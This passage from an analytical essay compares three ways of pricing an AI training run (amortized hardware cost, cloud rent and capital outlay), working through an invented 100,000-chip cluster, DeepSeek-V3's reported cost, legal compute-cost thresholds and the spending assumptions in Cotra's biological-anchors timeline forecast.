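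The $1.25 billion figure is also out of date. By October 2026 the two companies had amended their agreements, and Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, expected in December. Neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. An hourly price based on the new payment would require a new chip count, because the 325,000 GPUs apply to the June terms.

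### What the rent pays for

Economists use the user cost of capital to work out what a durable machine has to earn. Suppose somebody buys a chip for a price P, rents it out for a year and then sells it. The chip has lost a fraction d of its value, so the sale brings in P × (1 − d). Lending out the same money at an interest rate i would have brought in P × (1 + i). The owner does equally well either way if the rent is R, where:

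**R + P × (1 − d) = P × (1 + i)**

which simplifies to:

**R = P × (i + d)**

The owner also has to pay for electricity, the building and staff, and wants a profit. Tenants don't fill every hour, so the owner has to earn the year's capital cost in the hours when somebody is paying. The hourly rent is therefore roughly:

**hourly rent ≈ P × (i + d) / (8,760 × occupancy) + operating costs + margin**

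Occupancy is the share of hours that customers pay for. If annual interest is 10%, annual depreciation is 20% of the purchase price (a five-year life) and occupancy is 80%, the owner of the invented cluster has to earn $12,000 a year from each $40,000 chip to cover interest and depreciation. Over 7,008 paid hours, that is $1.71 an hour. Electricity adds $0.12 if idle chips draw little power, which leaves $0.67 of the $2.50 for the building, staff and profit.

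| Part of the rent | Per chip-hour | The invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $1.14 | $274 million |
| Interest | $0.57 | $137 million |
| Electricity | $0.12 | $29 million |
| Building, staff and profit | $0.67 | $160 million |
| Total | $2.50 | $600 million |

The remainder depends heavily on the assumptions. At 60% occupancy, the capital cost rises to $2.28 and only $0.10 is left. If the chips last three years instead of five, capital and electricity come to $2.59, so the owner loses money even before paying for the building and staff. A provider that buys chips at $40,000 and rents them out at $2.50 must therefore expect either that they will earn money for more than three years or that rents will rise.

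The calculation also charges interest on the full purchase price, which is right only for the first year. Later, the chips are worth less and tie up less money. To earn 10% on its money while charging the same rent for five years, a provider needs only $1.51 an hour for capital.

Fortune (2026) puts the margin that AI laboratories pay Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 30% or more, which would be at least $0.75 of a $2.50 rent. This figure and the lower $0.67 can both be right, because a company that buys chips with its own money reports the return on that money as profit, while the user-cost formula counts it as interest.

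Rents rise and fall with hardware prices, but by a smaller percentage. Akash Network, a marketplace for computing, calculates that a 17% increase in hardware prices adds about 8.5–12% to the hourly rate if hardware makes up 50–70% of a provider's costs. In the invented example, capital is 68% of the rent, so the same increase would add $0.29, or a little under 12%.

In the short run, though, rent depends on how scarce chips are. At the October 2025 price of $1.70, the owner of the hypothetical cluster couldn't have covered even the first-year capital cost. At the October 2026 price of $2.74, the owner would have had $0.91 left after capital and electricity. The formula gives the rent that makes new chips worth buying, but market rents can stay well above or below it for as long as it takes to build data centers or for old chips to wear out.

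### How rental and amortized estimates compare

The rental method requires prices as well as chip-hours. Cottier and colleagues collected 90 prices for the years 2015 to 2023 and matched each model with the cloud its developer was most likely to use, such as Google Cloud for Google's models and Microsoft's Azure for OpenAI's. They used the price nearest to the date when the developer probably obtained the chips, about two months before training began. When they had no price for the right chip, provider and date, they used the closest substitute.

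Based on cloud rental prices, the cost of training the most compute-intensive models grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 3.1. The amortized method gave 2.4, and the difference was not statistically significant. This agreement supports the growth rate, because the two methods use prices from different sources. They aren't fully independent, though, since both use the same estimates of chip-hours, and an error in those would affect both.

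Rental estimates were about twice as high as amortized estimates on average, and the ratio varied with the developer. Stanford's AI Index for 2024, which published an earlier set of the same rental estimates, gave $78 million for GPT-4, about twice the amortized $40 million. For Gemini Ultra it gave $191 million, more than six times the amortized $30 million. Google's cloud prices cover its chip design and its profit, which the amortized figure mostly leaves out. Gemini Ultra cost more than twice as much as GPT-4 by the rental estimates, but less than GPT-4 by the amortized ones.

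Cottier and colleagues' rental estimate for OPT-175B ($1.5 million) is 24% lower than the developer's own figure, and their estimate for BLOOM ($1.99 million) is 66% higher. The rental estimate was closer than the amortized estimate for OPT-175B but further off for BLOOM.

The study recommends amortized cost for frontier models wherever the data allow it, because the largest developers pay less than public cloud prices. Some own their chips, and others have private agreements with a cloud company. Owners don't pay another company's profit margin, so the rental price overstates what they spend. For the invented run, the rent is $600 million, which is 2.4 times the owner's amortized cost of $248 million, assuming five-year straight-line depreciation and no idle time.

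Still, the $248 million leaves out both interest and the money that the owner could have made by renting out the chips. SpaceX is an unusually clear example because it both trains models and rents chips to its competitors. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports Musk's warning that renting out computing capacity might be more profitable than developing new AI. It also reports that he told engineers they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs. Renting to others already brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. If SpaceX trains Grok on chips that Google would have rented, the run costs SpaceX the rent it gave up, whatever it originally paid for the chips.

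Forgone rent is a cost only if somebody would have paid it. An owner that could rent out 80% of the hours at $2.50 gives up $480 million in revenue by doing the invented run, not $600 million, and avoids the expense of serving those customers. In a glut the figure could be far lower. The rental price would also fall if Google offered its whole fleet. But in 2026 a large owner could find tenants easily. SpaceX told the American securities regulator that, if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", according to Cape Fear Advisors. In a shortage like that, rent is the better measure of what an owner gives up for a run, though amortized cost better reflects what it spends.

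### The price of DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek's $5.576 million is probably the best-known rental price of any training run, though few of the people who repeated it in early 2025 treated it as one. At the assumed $2 for an hour of an H800, pretraining accounts for nearly all of it:

| Stage | H800-hours | At $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the text length | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
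| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The sum excludes salaries and the earlier research and test runs. The table lists $10,000 for post-training but omits the cost of developing the other DeepSeek models whose data this stage depended on.

The figure of about $6 million attracted limited attention when the report came out in December 2024. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and its chatbot soon became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. On January 27, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company at the time. Many news reports and commentators treated the figure as the cost of R1, or as DeepSeek's total spending to catch up with American laboratories, and compared it with those laboratories' budgets of billions.

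DeepSeek built R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further, and the $5.576 million doesn't include that additional training. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek put the cost of the additional training at $294,000, also at $2 per H800-hour and excluding the base model. Adding it barely changes the total. The larger mistake was to compare the rental price of one successful run with other companies' spending on fleets of chips and years of research.

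The gap is smaller but still large when both figures measure the same thing. The AI Index's $78 million figure for GPT-4, also a rental price for a final training run, is 14 times DeepSeek's. GPT-4 was nearly two years older and was trained on older chips, so part of the gap comes from ordinary progress in hardware and algorithms.

Outside estimates of DeepSeek's hardware cover its whole fleet rather than the chips used for one training run. SemiAnalysis believed in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips of several types. It estimated $1.6 billion for the servers and another $944 million for running them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in the same month that 50,000 such chips would cost about $1 billion. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. If the chip count is right, DeepSeek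 trained V3 on about 4% of the fleet.

The two kinds of figure differ at any plausible rental price. At $1.70 per chip-hour the run would have cost $4.7 million, and at Amazon's on-demand H100 price of October 2026 it would have cost $19 million. DeepSeek's assumption of $2 per chip-hour was reasonable, and the final run was cheap.

### Training cost in law

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most expensive models need a definition of cost that works for developers who own their hardware and those who rent it. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety precautions from the developers of the largest models. Until 2027 it would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to calculate that cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training.

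Using the rental price spares regulators from arguing with companies about depreciation, and it stops a company from escaping the law by owning its chips. The choice of measure could have decided whether the law applied. On the hypothetical cluster, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 84 million chip-hours, which cost $211 million at a rent of $2.50 per chip-hour but $87 million at the amortized rate of $1.03. A developer that owned its chips would have been below the $100 million threshold if the bill had let it use its own depreciation charge.

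SB 1047 left developers to reasonably assess the average price, but did not specify whether to average posted prices, contracts or completed rentals. At 2026 H100 prices the choice would hardly have mattered, because the 84 million chip-hours cost more than $100 million at any rent above $1.19 an hour. It would have mattered more if rents had kept falling. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

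New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, used a similar definition of compute cost. It applied to developers that had trained at least one model using more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of compute, and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended law keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but replaces the $100 million spending test with annual revenue of more than $500 million, as in SB 53, which California adopted in September 2025. Revenue is recorded in a company's accounts, so checking whether a company is large enough for the law to apply doesn't require a price per chip-hour.

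## Capital outlay

Renting the invented cluster for 100 days costs $600 million, but only because an owner has already spent $4 billion on it. The second sum is the run's capital outlay:

**capital outlay = number of chips × acquisition cost per chip**

To calculate capital outlay, an analyst has to decide which equipment to count, but doesn't need to know the length of the run, the depreciation rate or the price of electricity.

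### From bare chips to a whole data center

The narrowest version counts only the chips. Wider versions add the rest of the servers, then the network between them, then the building with its cooling and power supply. Dividing the invented cluster's $40,000 per chip by Cottier and colleagues' factors for networking (1.23) and servers (1.64) gives the narrower figures:

| What counts | Per chip | The invented cluster |
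|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | $19,800 | $2.0 billion |
| Complete servers | $32,500 | $3.3 billion |
| Networked cluster | $40,000 | $4.0 billion |
| Whole data center | $55,000 | $5.5 billion |

The last row assumes that a data center facility costs about $10 billion per gigawatt, a figure from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The invented cluster draws 0.15 gigawatts including cooling, so its building would cost about $1.5 billion.

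Published figures for capital outlay include different assets. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the hardware of xAI's Colossus cost $7 billion as of March 2025, when it had 200,000 chips. That figure includes servers and networking but not the building or power plant, while Epoch AI's $32 billion figure for Stargate Abilene includes everything on the site.

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt data center also uses the widest boundary. It assumes a large American cloud company owns the site and fills it with Nvidia GB200 NVL72 racks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the total into $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works.

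Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership, which is a yearly cost rather than a purchase price. To add purchases to running costs, Epoch AI multiplies each purchase price by a capital recovery factor, the equal yearly payment per dollar that repays the price with interest over the equipment's life. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the building, which lasts longer. The whole site then costs $8.5 billion a year, including $0.9 billion to run it. Servers account for about $5.1 billion of that, and dividing by 0.24 gives a purchase price of about $21 billion, or 55% of the $38 billion outlay. Counting only servers would therefore nearly halve the outlay, and counting both servers and networking would give about two-thirds of it.

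The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. Epoch AI calculates about $13 billion a year if the servers and network last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. The outlay is $38 billion in both cases, so measuring it doesn't require an estimate of useful life.

Cost per gigawatt can refer to the power of the computing equipment or of the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI's $38 billion is for a gigawatt of computing equipment, while a gigawatt of total site power typically costs about $30 billion. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates $41 billion per gigawatt of total site power. Its example is a 200-megawatt campus that costs $8.2 billion and has about 167 megawatts left for computing equipment. That works out at $49 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, nearly 30% more than Epoch AI's figure.

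Some of that difference comes from the hardware and the power supply. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes newer racks at $4 million each, while Epoch AI's cost a little over $3 million according to 金融界's *图解｜建造并运营一座数据中心有多“烧钱”？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the estimate. Van Nieuwerburgh also allows $0.4 billion for substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection of the 200-megawatt campus, whereas the Chinese summary lists utility works at $20 million a year for the full gigawatt, equivalent to about $150 million up front. Epoch AI assumes that the site gets all its electricity from the grid, and a site that generates its own would probably cost more. At the high end, The Information reports an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang of as much as $50 billion per gigawatt.

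Estimates made before construction can be far off. The price of a Michigan data center campus for Oracle had risen from $7 billion to $16 billion by the time its developer secured financing (Tolomia, 2026, *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag*).

### GPT-4 and the growth of outlays

Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy, which is 20 times their amortized estimate. Their depreciation formula explains nearly all of this gap. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 on Nvidia's A100s, which had gone on sale in May 2020. If delivery took 90 days, the chips were about a year and nine months old when the 95-day run began, and had kept 57% of their value. The run then used up about 8% of that remaining value, which is a little under 5% of the purchase price, or $38 million. Electricity accounts for roughly the rest of the amortized estimate.

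The capital outlay was 20 times the hardware charge mainly because the training run was short. If the chips had been new, the outlay would still have been about 12 times the charge.

From 40 estimates of purchase cost, Cottier and colleagues found that outlays grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 3.0. The amortized cost of a run depends on both the price of the cluster and the length of the run, so dividing the growth in amortized cost (2.4 times a year) by the growth in run length (1.2 times a year) should also give the growth in outlay. That calculation gives about 2. They attribute the discrepancy to the different AI models in each analysis, and call 2.5 "slightly faster" than 2. Over five years, outlays would grow 98-fold at the higher rate and 32-fold at the lower one.

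Pilz and colleagues studied clusters instead of models. They took 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they started operating between 2019 and early 2025, and found that hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. They say this is slower than the 2.4 for amortized cost because training runs are getting longer and spending on research staff is rising. Staff spending can't explain the difference, because the 2.4 covers only hardware and electricity. Longer runs are enough to explain it. They use a figure of 1.4 times a year for the growth in run length at the frontier, and 2.4 divided by 1.4 is about 1.7.

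Their result favors the lower rate, but their list includes government supercomputers built for science. The performance of the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7 times a year, compared with 1.9 times for public ones, so the price of the clusters that train frontier models probably also grew faster than 1.9 times a year.

Newer sites also suggest faster growth. The trend found by Pilz and colleagues implies a cluster with $25 billion of hardware in June 2027, and one with $200 billion of hardware and a $90 billion facility in 2030. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would be complete by September 2027 at a total cost of more than $100 billion. Even if a third of that pays for the building and land, the hardware would cost well over twice the $25 billion implied by the trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*,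 the record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months in the study by Pilz and colleagues.

### The ratio of outlay to amortized hardware cost

With straight-line depreciation, a run that uses the whole cluster is responsible for a share of the purchase price equal to its share of the cluster's useful life:

**amortized hardware cost = capital outlay × run length / useful life**

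Dividing the outlay by this cost gives:

**capital outlay / amortized hardware cost = useful life / run length**

The ratio of capital outlay to amortized hardware cost is the cluster's useful life divided by the length of the run, because the price of the chips cancels out. The hypothetical $4 billion cluster lasts five years, or 1,825 days, and the run takes 100 days, so the amortized cost is $219 million and the ratio is about 18. Adding $29 million of electricity to the amortized cost lowers the ratio to 16. Before electricity, the ratio would be 11 with a useful life of three years and 22 with six.

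If a run uses only part of the cluster, its amortized cost shrinks but the price of the cluster doesn't:

**capital outlay / amortized hardware cost = useful life / (run length × share of the cluster in use)**

| The run | Outlay for the whole cluster | Amortized hardware cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips, 100 days | $4 billion | $219 million | 18 |
| All chips, 200 days | $4 billion | $438 million | 9 |
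| All chips, 270 days | $4 billion | $592 million | 7 |
| Half the chips, 100 days | $4 billion | $110 million | 37 |
| Half the chips, 200 days | $4 billion | $219 million | 18 |

Epoch AI thinks training runs longer than about 270 days don't make economic sense, so capital outlay is unlikely to be much less than 7 times the amortized hardware cost if the hardware lasts five years.

The last row describes the same amount of computation as the first, done at half the speed. If the developer buys only the 50,000 chips that this slower run needs, the outlay falls to $2 billion, while the amortized hardware cost and the rental price stay the same. The outlay therefore depends on how much computation the developer wants per day, while the other two measures depend on the total.

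### The case for and against

Capital outlay is useful for judging barriers to entry and financial risk mainly because somebody has to pay for all 100,000 chips before a run on them can start. A newcomer with $248 million could cover the amortized cost of the hypothetical run but couldn't buy even a tenth of the cluster.

Capital outlay is also easier to estimate than amortized cost. Cottier and colleagues consider their estimates of purchase cost accurate to within a factor of two for models trained on GPUs. Their estimates of amortized cost are less certain, mainly because they also depend on the number of chip-hours. This advantage nearly disappears for Google's TPUs, because both estimates rely on a guess at the chip's price.

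But the outlay is a poor measure of what one run costs when the cluster does other work. Over five years, the invented cluster could do 18 runs of 100 days each. Charging each run the full price would total $72 billion for hardware that cost $4 billion. The amortized hardware costs of those runs add up to $3.9 billion, and the rest of the $4 billion covers the 25 days left over. So it makes no sense to add up the outlays of several runs on one cluster, or to subtract one from a company's yearly budget as though the hardware had no value left when the run ended.

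Outlays are still useful for studying barriers to entry, because a developer has to pay for the first run before it can benefit from a second one that may be cheap. But the $4 billion can't measure both the sum a developer must raise and the sum it uses up. The difference depends on what happens to the cluster afterwards.

### Hard cases

**The owner sells the cluster after one run.** At Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate, the hypothetical cluster would still be worth about $3.66 billion after 100 days. Selling it at that price would lose the owner about $340 million, plus $88 million in interest at 8%. If the best offer were $2 billion, the loss would be $2 billion plus interest. The run costs the full $4 billion only if nobody will buy the equipment afterwards. That risk is hard to measure in advance. Van Nieuwerburgh compares lending against GPUs with lending against aircraft, and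 notes that AI hardware has a shorter economic life and a less certain later value.

A developer that expects to resell its hardware still has to finance the whole $4 billion at the start, so a good resale market reduces how much it could lose but does little to lower the barrier to entry. A good resale market might help indirectly, because lenders offer better terms when they can recover more by seizing the hardware.

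A cluster built for training can serve customers afterwards. xAI built Colossus 1 in 2024 to train Grok and hadn't planned to lease it out, but SpaceXAI later leased it to Anthropic. Elon Musk wrote, in a post quoted by Willison, that training had already moved to Colossus 2 by then. If 200,000 of Colossus 1's chips each earned $2.35 an hour, the one-year contract price in March 2026, they would bring in $343 million a month. At that rate, rent would cover the estimated $7 billion hardware cost in a little over 20 months, before electricity and other expenses. Charging all $7 billion to Grok would therefore greatly overstate what it cost to train.

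But in 2024, xAI had no such tenant and still had to find the $7 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, attributes the lease's high profit margin to the capital expense being already "sunk", meaning that the owner had spent the money whether or not anyone rented the chips. Later income doesn't remove the risk. Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management, told Fortune (2026) that the cancellation clauses in SpaceX's leases could let customers leave if cheaper capacity became available. The owner would then have to find another use for the chips.

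**The run takes place at several sites.** Pilz and colleagues expect that companies may increasingly split training runs between locations, because a single cluster that followed their trend to 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of power. If the invented run used half of the 100,000 chips at each of two sites, the sites would cost $8 billion together, but the run would need only $4 billion of hardware. It seems more reasonable to count only the chips that work on the run at the same time, their share of the buildings, and the cost of connecting the sites. The amortized cost of the chips doesn't depend on where they are.

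A company's total outlay across all its sites can also overstate the cost of the hardware it could use for one run. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, Colossus 1 was not uniform enough to join a larger training cluster, so the combined outlay for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 would not have been the price of a single training cluster.

A developer that rents the hypothetical cluster has no capital outlay, although the cluster's owner still had to spend $4 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power. Neither has a public credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh argues that they in effect rent the large cloud companies' creditworthiness along with their chips.

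The cloud company may not own everything either. Van Nieuwerburgh gives the example of Hyperion, a two-gigawatt data center project in which Meta sold an 80% stake. The total investment is about $30 billion, or $15 billion per gigawatt, which is far too little for a finished AI data center and probably leaves out the servers. Different investors can therefore pay for the building and the computers on the same site, and no single company's accounts would show the full outlay.

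Renting weakens the argument about barriers to entry, at least for established developers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest AI laboratories plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than they earn in profit and possibly more than they could raise themselves, but it concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. A new company without large revenues or a well-known model would find it harder to persuade a cloud provider to build for it. A renter must be able to sign and honor a long contract, and it risks the amount the contract obliges it to pay, such as the $2.19 billion for a year on the invented cluster.

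The outlay thus measures what the whole chain of owners, lenders and tenants had to finance, and it is the developer's own expense only if the developer buys the cluster. The three prices of the invented run below assume a five-year useful life with no idle time, a rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, and an outlay that covers the networked cluster but not the building:

| Measure | The invented run | Per chip-hour | Multiple of amortized cost |
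|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware cost, with electricity | $248 million | $1.03 | 1 |
| Cloud rental price | $600 million | $2.50 | 2.4 |
| Capital outlay | $4 billion | $16.67 | 16 |

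## What compute-based timeline models mean by the cost of a run

The invented run performs about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar of amortized cost, 4.7 × 10¹⁷ per dollar of rent and 7.1 × 10¹⁶ per dollar of capital outlay. A compute-based timeline model multiplies a number of this kind by a budget:

**affordable computation = willingness to spend × FLOP per dollar**

Combining a hardware budget with a rental price makes the result nearly seven times too high. Forecasters seldom say which measure they mean, so readers often have to infer it from the forecast's inputs.

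### The money in Cotra's forecast

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written while Cotra worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, presents the best-known model of this kind. Cotra estimated, mostly by comparison with the human brain, how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Under the hypotheses Cotra considered most likely, the median requirement is between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how long the AI has to act before it can learn whether it did well.

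The rest of the model estimates when somebody could pay for that much computation. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, in 2020 dollars. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, the most expensive published run at the time was DeepMind's AlphaStar, which cost roughly $1 million. Spending therefore had to double every six months for five years. Cotra guessed that companies had already done unpublished runs costing $2–8 million, so spending could grow a little more slowly.

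After 2025, spending doubles about every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. It then grows only at that economy's growth rate, which Cotra put at 3% a year.

Sources differ on the model's doubling time. The template spreadsheet for Cotra's report gives two years, as does *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary by the blogger Scott Alexander. But the calculations behind *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a comparison by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, list Cotra's figure as 2.5 years. Cotra's halving time for the price of computation is also 2.5 years, so the listed figure may be a copying error.

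Cotra gives spending of $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040, and concludes that "this suggests a doubling time of about two years", which is rounded from 2.26 years. A doubling time of exactly two years would give $181 billion in 2040, and 2.5 years would give $64 billion. Starting from an American GDP of $21 trillion in 2020, spending would reach the ceiling of 1% of GDP in about 2042 if it doubled every two years, and in about 2047 if it doubled every 2.5 years.

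Cotra's template forecasts the price of computation separately. It assumes that a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that this amount doubles every 2.5 years, up to a limit of 10²⁴. By 2040 a dollar buys 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so $100 billion buys 2.6 × 10³⁰. This is about a quarter of the lowest median requirement, before any allowance for better algorithms, which reduce the computation needed. The full model gave a probability of about 46% that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2050. Cotra's own median date for transformative AI was 2050, until an update in 2022 moved it to 2040.

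### A rental price per FLOP

Cotra's price of computation is a rental price. Hadshar quotes Cotra's explanation from 2022: "I was using the rental price of a V100 (~$1/hour)". The V100 is an Nvidia chip two generations older than the H100.

The numbers in the report fit this. A V100 has a 16-bit peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At Cotra's assumed utilization of one-third, it performs 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour, so a dollar buys that much computation if the chip rents for $1 an hour. AlphaStar's training took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have cost roughly $870,000 at that price, close to the $1 million in the report. Halving the template's 2025 figure twice gives 1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2020, a slightly higher price but in the same range. DeepMind trained AlphaStar on TPUs belonging to Google, its sister company, so the $1 million is what renting comparable chip time would have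 cost, not what anyone paid.

One dollar an hour was a low rent for a V100, though not the lowest. Cloudmaven's *Compute power in the cloud* lists on-demand prices of $2.95 to $3.06 an hour at Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and $0.61 to $0.93 for capacity the provider can take back. Early in the pandemic, Lambda's *Cutting the cost of deep learning* advertised a server with eight V100s for $4.40 an hour, or $0.55 per chip. Cotra's figure is about a third of the big providers' on-demand price. It is plausible as a negotiated price, although Cotra later thought large companies paid two to three times less.

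The H100, a newer chip, provides another check on the 2025 forecast. At one-third utilization, it performs 1.19 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. If a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, an hour of H100 time should cost $2.97, or about $3.70 after adjusting for inflation between 2020 and 2025. Actual H100 rental prices in 2025 and 2026 ranged from $1.70 an hour on a one-year contract to $3.53 for the median on-demand offer. The forecast is far below the invented run's capital outlay of $16.67 per chip-hour, but it is only about three times the amortized cost of $1.03, and a five-year price forecast can easily be wrong by a factor of three. The result is therefore consistent with Cotra's own account of which measure the forecast used, but isn't enough to establish it.

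The forecast also came this close partly by luck. In 2022, Cotra listed three ways in which the original estimate had made computation too expensive:

- The A100, which came out in 2020, offered two to three times as much computation per dollar as the V100.
- Large companies paid two to three times less than $1 for a V100-hour.
- Utilization had improved from a third to perhaps a half.

Together, these corrections cut the estimated price of computation to about a ninth. The calculations behind Hadshar's comparison put Cotra's revised figure for 2025 at 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. At 50% utilization, an H100-hour would then cost $0.47, which is less than half the amortized cost in the invented run and little more than a quarter of the cheapest contract price above. Using better information about 2020 made the 2025 forecast much worse because the original estimate had two errors that roughly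 cancelled out. It started from too high a price and then assumed that the price would fall faster than it did.

There is a further complication in how Cotra expected the price to fall. *Transformative AI and Compute* sets out the reasons for a possible 144-fold improvement over about 20 years:

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 |
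| Chipmakers spread development costs over more years of production | 2 |
| Buyers spread the purchase price over more years of use | 2 |
| Economies of scale and further specialization | 2 |

Most of the listed changes would lower any measure of cost. But if chips improve more slowly and owners keep them for longer, the amortized cost falls, and rental prices should fall too, while the up-front price of a cluster stays the same. For a forecast based on capital outlay, the same list gives a 72-fold improvement instead of a 144-fold one. Switching measures in Cotra's model therefore requires changing the price trend as well as the starting price.

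### What 1% of GDP would pay for

Cotra based the spending ceiling on two American megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, for an average of 0.34% a year. Apollo cost about 3.6%, spread over its four most expensive years, for an average of 0.9% a year. Cotra concluded that the most anyone would spend on the computation for a single training run is about 1% of the largest country's GDP.

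The Manhattan Project and Apollo figures are the costs of entire programs, including construction. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into plants for making uranium and plutonium, chiefly at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the government kept using the sites for decades. Apollo is a less clear case, because it spent most of its money on spacecraft and launch vehicles and used up most of what it flew. *Project Apollo 1960*, a table of the program's costs, lists $17.7 billion for spacecraft and launch vehicles and $5.2 billion for construction, tracking and overhead, out of a total of $25.8 billion. But the government had to finance both programs in advance, whether or not they left any lasting assets, and neither program could rent its main facilities from an existing owner. The comparison with megaprojects therefore suggests a limit on capital outlay, whereas Cotra's FLOP per dollar comes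 from rental prices.

American GDP is now about $30 trillion, which puts the ceiling at roughly $300 billion. At the invented run's prices and with a run of 100 days, the amount of computation this buys depends on what the money is for:

| What the $300 billion pays for | Chips | Computation | Purchase price of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation and electricity | 121 million | 3.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | $4.8 trillion |
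| Rent | 50 million | 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | $2.0 trillion |
| Buying the hardware for this run alone | 7.5 million | 2.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP | $0.3 trillion |

The last column is a problem for the two larger figures. For a rented run at the ceiling, somebody would have to spend $2 trillion on hardware, nearly 7% of a year's GDP. On the amortized reading, where the $300 billion covers only depreciation and electricity, the hardware would cost 16% of GDP, and the chips would draw about 180 gigawatts, more than a third of the average electricity use of the United States. A run of 270 days would need fewer chips, but buying them would still cost about $740 billion on the rental reading and $1.8 trillion on the amortized one. It makes little sense to call 1% of GDP the limit of what a country would spend if the run depends on somebody else spending several times as much.

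Megaprojects last for years, and hardware purchases could too. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes Cotra's ceiling as up to 1% of GDP for up to five years. Spending $300 billion a year on hardware for five years would buy 37.5 million of the invented cluster's chips, which would perform 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, three-quarters of the rental figure. But that spending would total 5% of a year's GDP, more than Apollo and about three times as much as the Manhattan Project. Cotra's own wording also limits the spending on one run, not the yearly budget of a program. If a program spent Apollo's total, 3.6% of a year's GDP, on chips, they would perform about 7.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, roughly half the rental figure.

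The amortized reading is easier to defend if the ceiling is the amount a society would give up for one run. A government that spends $300 billion on chips and later uses them for other work hasn't given up $300 billion for the run. But it still had to raise the full $300 billion, and Cotra's argument from megaprojects is mainly about how much a government or company could raise for a sufficiently attractive goal.

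Cotra's estimate of $100 billion for 2040 holds up better than the ceiling, although it also starts from what companies could finance. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Cotra thought that a large technology company might borrow another $100–500 billion, or 10–50% of its market value. Cotra therefore guessed that a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a whole project by 2040. The project's total cost could be 2–10 times the cost of computing the final run, because it also covers salaries, data and smaller experiments.

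That allowance happens to be large enough to cover buying the hardware. Buying the hypothetical cluster costs 6.7 times as much as renting it for the run, but a company that bought it, trained its final model on it and used the remaining time for experiments could plausibly stay within Cotra's range. The 1% ceiling has no such allowance, because it applies only to the final run's computation. If the ceiling were a limit on hardware purchases, the equivalent rental limit would be $45 billion, or 0.15% of GDP, and Cotra's spending curve would reach it in about 2036 instead of 2042.

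The choice of cost measure has a modest effect on the forecast date at which transformative AI becomes affordable. Once spending is at the ceiling, affordable computation grows because chips get cheaper, algorithms improve and the economy expands. If cheaper chips and better algorithms each double it every 2.5 years, all three factors together multiply it by about 1.8 a year. At that rate, counting the purchase price of the hardware instead of rent delays any given run by a little over three years, and counting amortized cost instead of rent brings it forward by a year and a half. By comparison, going from the lowest to the highest of Cotra's median requirements takes about 28 years at the same rate. The choice matters far more when comparing the model's dollar figures with what companies actually spend.

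### What other forecasts count

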